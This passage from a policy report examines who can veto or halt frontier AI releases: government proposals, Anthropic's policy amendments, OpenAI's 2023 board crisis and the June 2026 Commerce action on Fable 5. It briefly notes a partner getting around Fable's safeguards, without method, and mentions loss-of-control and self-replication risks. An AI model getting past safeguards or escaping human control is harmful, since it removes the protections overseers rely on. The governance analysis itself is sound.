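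The case also shows how hard it can be for a public authority to get the evidence it needs. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI before he sued. The complaint alleges that the company responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI trained and released new models in the four months between the attack and the lawsuit.

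### Has any developer offered a private outsider a veto?

No frontier developer is known to have given an outside body a binding veto over its safety decisions. Microsoft's role in the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI came closest, but Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner and apparently ignored the board.

Companies sometimes give outsiders a veto over their decisions. When a bank lends to a company, it often insists on a clause that forbids the company from selling major assets or taking on more debt without the bank's consent. The company agrees because it needs the money. An evaluator such as METR has much less to offer an AI developer in return for a veto, since the developer can get most of the benefit to its reputation by giving the evaluator access and ignoring its advice.

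A developer could sign a contract like the one OpenAI has with its own nonprofit, requiring an evaluator's approval for certain releases. It could file the contract with an attorney general and let a court settle disputes. The evaluator, a small nonprofit, might not want this power, because the developer's investors would blame it for their losses if it wrongly blocked a model worth billions, and victims would blame it if it wrongly approved a harmful one.

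### Proposals for new powers

Most proposals would give the veto to a government. The table includes two bills in Congress and a plan by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what test | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government, after a third party has tested the model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Deployment, including of models already released |
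| Third Way, August 2026 | A federal agency or licensed private auditors | Whether the model is safe to release | Public release, for a limited time |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senior federal officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Development, internal use and release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | An auditor's report of imminent catastrophic risk | Models in use or in development |
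| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The Department of Energy | Whether the developer has taken part in federal testing | Deployment |
| ControlAI, 2024 | A national regulator | Whether the developer qualifies for a licence | Training above a set amount of computing power |

Anthropic's proposal is unusual because a developer is asking for the government to have a veto over its products. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. Models above a computing threshold would be tested for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on these grounds, and the law would have to protect developers from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good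 decisions, and he thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks.

Amodei's outline gives the government power only over deployment and doesn't specify whether that includes internal use. This leaves a gap for automated research, because a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company, perhaps long before customers get it.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes keeping a model off the market if it fails a mandatory review. Any block would have to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could carry out the review. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. The time limit protects developers from an indefinite refusal, but if a block expires while experts still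 disagree, the developer can presumably release the model unless the regulator can renew the block.

#### Seventy-two hours and then a judge

The most detailed procedure comes from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under this proposal, senior officials named in the law could issue an emergency order, such as one stopping a training run, with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period.

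At both stages, therefore, a lack of response favours the developer. This should discourage officials from issuing orders they can't defend, but they would have little time to gather evidence about a model they might never have seen. ARI proposes to address this by placing government examiners permanently inside each large developer, as the Federal Reserve does at the biggest banks. The examiners would have to report any imminent danger at once, so officials would already have some information.

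ARI expects emergency orders to be rare because each developer's safety framework would already have to state when it will stop. It also proposes that whenever people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until they resolve the dispute. This reverses current practice, in which the developer carries on while outsiders object. The rule is the boldest part of the blueprint, which doesn't specify who may raise a dispute or how long one can last. If any examiner could raise one, each would have a veto with no 72-hour limit.

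#### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Private auditors would check developers' safety practices, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. A model that nobody has reported would go on sale as usual.

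As introduced, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory for advanced models but would not stop a developer from deploying a model after alarming results. It would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Congress would decide later, on the department's advice, what should follow from a bad result.

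ControlAI proposes the earliest intervention. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would require a developer to get a licence before training a model above a certain size. This would prevent the dangers that arise during testing and internal use, but the regulator would have to judge the model before it existed, from its size and the developer's plans.

Congress had passed none of these by mid-November, when Reuters described legislators as still debating regulation, including a bill for independent security audits.

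### The argument for a veto

Advocates of a veto argue that developers bear only part of the harm their models can do, so they will sometimes release a model when society would be better off if they didn't. They add that some of this harm is irreversible, so fines and recalls may come too late, and that weaker forms of outside authority fail when the stakes are highest, because that is when a developer has most to gain from ignoring them. They conclude that someone else needs the power to stop a release. This conclusion also assumes that the veto holder would use that power better than the developer, and most of the objections concern that assumption.

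#### Divided costs and wrongful refusals

California's complaint makes a practical version of the first claim, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in it had done nothing to cause and repair the damage.

The best objection to a binding veto is that its holder, too, bears only part of the consequences. An official will be named in the newspapers if she approves a model that helps someone carry out an attack, but patients will never know if she refuses one that would have helped to cure their disease, so she has good reason to refuse too often. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, acknowledges that agencies like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years or even decades to act. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used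 it for years.

In the invented example, releasing the model is worth 100, and a dangerous model does harm of 1,000. Ignoring the possible fix, society should want a release when the risk is below 10%. The developer bears a fifth of the harm, so it will release at any risk below 50%. An official with the opposite bias, who counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the benefit because she gets so little credit for it, would refuse at any risk above 1%.

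The official will therefore wrongly block models with a risk between 1% and 10%, and the developer will wrongly release those with a risk between 10% and 50%. If risks are spread evenly within each range, society loses an average of 45 from each wrongly blocked model and 200 from each wrongly released one. The official's mistakes do more total damage only if models in the lower range are more than about four and a half times as common as those in the upper range.

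That could easily be true of ordinary AI products, most of which are fairly safe, but it is less likely for models that have already shown signs of dangerous abilities. Keeping the veto narrow therefore answers the objection. Amodei's four areas do this, while a regulator that could refuse a chatbot for giving poor financial advice would make the official's kind of mistake much more often.

#### Irreversible harm and delay

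California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. By contrast, a regulator that wrongly blocks a release can usually lift the block, and the developer can release the model the next day.

Time lost to a veto can't be recovered, and a model that waits half a year may be obsolete. Delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors, or leave hospitals open to attack if it would have found flaws in their software. Sexton suggests releasing models in tiers, so that people who defend critical infrastructure get them first. This would reduce the harm from delaying cyber models in particular.

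The value of a delay depends on what people learn from it. Suppose that waiting a month reduces the value of a release from 100 to 90, and that tests during the month would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The regulator would then approve a safe model and block a dangerous one. On these numbers, waiting is better than an immediate release if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1.1%. If the tests would catch only half of the dangerous models, this threshold rises to about 2.2%.

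If the tests would reveal nothing, a month's delay wastes 10. This is the main danger of a veto in a field where nobody can yet prove that a model is safe. A regulator that remains uncertain can keep asking for another month, and the tenth month might teach it no more than the first. Third Way's time limits and ARI's deadlines for courts are sensible protections, but they would work better if each time the regulator asked for an extension, it had to explain which test it still wanted to run and how the result could change its decision.

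#### Political use

A government with a veto could use it to punish a company that criticised the president, or to help one that donated to his campaign. Sexton thinks this is one of the main drawbacks of giving the power directly to the executive branch, and cites the June 2026 order that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Even an honest decision can look political, and OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is a mild version of this objection, since Bonta is an elected official and other developers have had similar incidents.

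Supporters can reply that officials can already pressure developers, and that a law would at least make officials give reasons. Anthropic would restrict the grounds for a refusal, and ARI would require evidence that persuades a judge. These are good safeguards against a clumsy abuse of power but weaker against a careful one, because judges tend to defer to the executive when it cites national security, and the evidence about a model's abilities may be classified.

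Private veto holders would be less exposed to political pressure but would face commercial pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay their own auditors. ARI would route such fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one developer, and require auditors to rotate. The same measures would help if auditors ever held a veto.

#### High stakes and careless rivals

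The weaker forms of authority rely mainly on bad publicity. In the invented example, a public cost of just over 40 was enough to stop the release when no fix existed. If the model had been worth ten times as much to the developer, stopping it would have taken a public cost of about 940. The most capable models are likely to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so bad publicity will probably be less effective at stopping the release of dangerous models.

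Opponents reply that a veto is also most harmful in these cases, because rivals won't wait. If OpenAI's committee halted a very capable model for six months, Google or a Chinese developer might release a similar one with weaker safeguards. The public would face the same danger, and the more careful company would have lost money and influence. This is a strong objection to a veto over a single company. It means a committee that cared only about humanity's interests might reasonably approve a model it considered dangerous.

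The objection that a veto would let careless rivals take over the market is much weaker if the veto covers everyone. The European Commission can act against any developer that sells a model in Europe, so a careless rival can't simply take over there. An American law would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which include most of the developers at the frontier. Each company can point to the others as a reason not to stop, and a shared rule would remove that excuse.

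An American veto would not stop development abroad, and China's own clearance rules would do little to restrain models offered only outside China. An American regulator could keep a dangerous Chinese service off the American market more easily than it could stop people from downloading published weights. For dangers that cross borders, such as a pathogen or a computer worm, even a national veto would need some agreement between the American and Chinese governments. Without one, the regulator would have to estimate how soon a foreign rival could match the blocked model, and whether that delay would justify the block's drawbacks.

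## Who can change, bypass or withdraw the arrangement

An outsider's power is easy to remove if the document that grants it is easy to change. Suppose Anthropic gave METR a veto in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR used it to block a valuable model. Anthropic's Board could delete the veto and release the model the same week.

In the earlier invented example, when no fix exists, the developer gains 40 by releasing the model. If bad publicity from removing a reviewer's veto lost the developer 10, the developer would still gain 30 overall. A veto that the developer can remove at will therefore works much like a comply-or-explain review, since it stops the release only if that loss is more than 40.

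### Four kinds of document

The table compares the usual rules in the United States. The row on charters describes Delaware companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business.

| Document | Who can change it | How fast | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | The developer | In a day, if its board is ready to vote | Usually nobody, unless a law requires the developer to follow the policy or the policy misled people |
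| Contract | The parties, by agreement | As soon as they agree | The parties, and sometimes outsiders whom they meant to benefit |
| Corporate charter | The board and the stockholders | Weeks or months | Mainly stockholders |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president's or governor's signature | Usually months or years | Whoever the statute names, often a public authority |

Law can give a voluntary policy some force. California's SB 53, for example, penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. But a developer can change its framework first, and the act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public may learn of the change only after it is made.

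A contract protects an outsider who is a party to it, but not members of the public who rely on it. Microsoft and OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to remove most of the reasons for their expert panel on artificial general intelligence about six months after announcing it. OpenAI's memorandum with California is harder to weaken because the other party is supposed to represent the public, although a future attorney general could agree to weaker terms.

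Charters are harder to change, but they are enforced mostly by investors. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. If such a company is listed on a stock exchange, stockholders can sue over directors' failure to do this if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that suffered a cyberattack because of a model could not bring this kind of lawsuit unless it owned enough shares.

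Statutes take the longest to repeal, but officials can stop enforcing a rule long before it is repealed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An executive order is weaker still, since a president can revoke one with a signature.

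### How Anthropic amends its policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (Long-Term Benefit Trust). The Board therefore only has to consult the Trust when changing the rules that define the Trust's own powers under the policy. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

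In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. The Board could take both powers back by the same procedure. The Trust's right to elect directors is better protected because the Board can't remove it by amending the policy. Trustees who lost their review powers could in time elect directors willing to restore them, but a disputed model might be on sale long before then.

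A company can also hire the people who oversee it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) carries a notice that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the Trust had appointed as a trustee, would become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Even if he was an excellent choice, trustees who know that the company might later employ them have a reason to avoid a bitter dispute with it.

Anthropic had loosened its policy in smaller ways before the 2026 rewrite. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question didn't call for protection against those few. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model.

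#### The end of the commitment to pause

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused while others continued without strong protections would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Anthropic dropped the commitment even though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

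Narrower commitments replaced it. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their precautions. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges what its competitors are doing, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

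Holden Karnofsky has publicly defended the rewrite. He has a large personal stake in Anthropic, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He says he always regarded the first policy as a draft that would change with experience, perhaps beyond recognition, because nobody had written such a framework before. He also thinks the old policy created bad incentives around declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy's original aim was for voluntary commitments to lead to regulation binding every developer, but political support for that was much weaker than he had hoped. He points out that his earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses for a developer whose rivals ignored the rules.

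Critics accept that they expected Anthropic to revise its safeguards, but they also expected it to keep its promise to pause. One says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Others say that people chose careers because of it. They argue that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if its rivals did too, it could have written that down. They add that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

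Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it, though he suspects the complaint has some truth. He also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The old commitment was less absolute than some critics suggest. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. That exception applied only once a rival had reached that point, but Anthropic dropped the whole commitment in 2026 because it thought such a situation was likely to arise. The critics are therefore right that Anthropic withdrew something substantial. Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, and people who had relied on the promise had no practical way to enforce it.

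Other developers besides Anthropic have changed course. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have backed away from safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even a power written into a company's founding documents can fail when its holder uses it. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could legally dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

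Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company surviving. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement to reinstate Altman under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

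Nobody had amended the charter, and no court had overruled the directors. If they had refused to give way, they might have controlled a company with hardly any staff. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but not real authority.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive rather than vetoing a model, and the company's summary of a later outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Halting one release would ask much less of employees than removing a popular chief executive. But employees could still threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI, if the release were valuable enough. OpenAI's directors had also weakened their position by explaining so little to the staff and the public.

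### The American intervention of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government held back two developers' models on uncertain legal authority. On 2 June, Trump had signed his executive order on voluntary government access to new models. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards.

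On 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including access for foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government acted after Amazon, which it described as a trusted partner, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one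 demonstration of exploiting a flaw.

Most of the public detail about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government could have published its own technical case but didn't, so outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a real danger or overreacted to a routine bug.

#### Whether Commerce had the power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such letters are common in the chip trade with China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

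The letter's legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person.

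It is also doubtful that answering a user's question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now.

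Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to Commerce, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the export rules already deal with a similar case. With a lot of work, people can reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

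A legal software company that used Fable and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to settle the question.

#### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, around 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

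Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited preview at the government's request, with partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". In a memo to staff quoted by The Decoder, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

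Altman's memo is the better evidence of how the preview worked, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff. The reported warning is less certain, but if it did happen, it came just after Altman had seen what Commerce could do to a competitor that had already released its model. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and Altman objected on X to "the government picking the customers".

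#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

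Anthropic made promises in return. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick as saying that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". According to DW, Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

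OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, Stan (2026) describes it as the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

#### Was this licensing?

ARI thinks the two interventions created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". There is a good case for the first half of that description. Anthropic needed a licence, and Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI waited for government support before its general release, as a licence applicant would.

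The word "scheme" is harder to justify, because in an ordinary licensing system a company can find out in advance whether it needs a licence, what it must prove and how to challenge a refusal. Anthropic learned that it needed a licence three days after its release, from a letter that gave no details of the security concern. OpenAI is not known to have received any legal order, and the June executive order had only invited developers to take part. Two cases in one month also don't establish that every developer had to ask for permission.

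The government's treatment of Anthropic looks more like the use of a power to withdraw a released model, and its treatment of OpenAI looks more like a sign-off without published conditions. Both depended on the judgment of a few officials. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, but said its own treatment fell short of the transparent, fair and technically grounded process it wants.

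The intervention was effective, but it was no more durable than a voluntary policy. The government imposed the controls on Anthropic without warning and removed them 18 days later, and Congress did not vote on either decision. A future administration could choose not to act on a far more dangerous model, and it would not have to repeal anything to do so.

### Making a grant of authority hard to withdraw

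Outside enforcement matters most because developers rarely punish themselves for breaking promises. Microsoft apparently faced no penalty for bypassing the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI, and evaluators could not sue when OpenAI's contracts gave them less access than Altman had pledged. California, by contrast, can go to court if OpenAI releases a model that its Safety and Security Committee has halted. A court order would not stop employees from leaving, as they threatened to do in 2023, but they would gain less by forcing out the committee's members if the halt remained legally binding.

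If a developer must give notice before an amendment, the amendment is less useful for winning a particular dispute. In the invented example, the developer gained 30 by deleting the veto and releasing its model at once. If the model lost 10 in value each month, a three-month notice period would eliminate that gain. Notice would also give employees, customers and legislators time to object. But a developer that expected a dispute could announce the amendment while the model was still in training.

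Anthropic could close that gap by requiring the Trust's consent to any amendment that reduced the Trust's powers. Removing this requirement would also have to need the Trust's consent, or the Board could delete the requirement first and the powers afterwards. The requirement would be safer in the company's charter, but stockholders could still remove it unless the charter required the Trust's consent for that too.

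Requiring an outside reviewer's consent for every change to a developer's safety policy would go too far, because some early rules turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that the level of ability it had first considered didn't call for those safeguards. A reviewer that could block every correction might keep a developer working on the wrong danger. The reviewer needs a say mainly over changes to its own role, including changes to the thresholds that determine when the developer must consult it.

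An outsider also needs money that the developer doesn't control. A developer that can't remove a reviewer's veto could still decline to renew the reviewer's funding, and the reviewer would soon be unable to pay staff to examine the models. Paying several years of funding in advance into an independent fund would prevent this, as would a fee set by law. A government body has the same weakness if legislators can cut its budget after an unpopular decision. METR already evaluates models without payment from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access, so a durable arrangement would have to guarantee access for as long as it guarantees funding.
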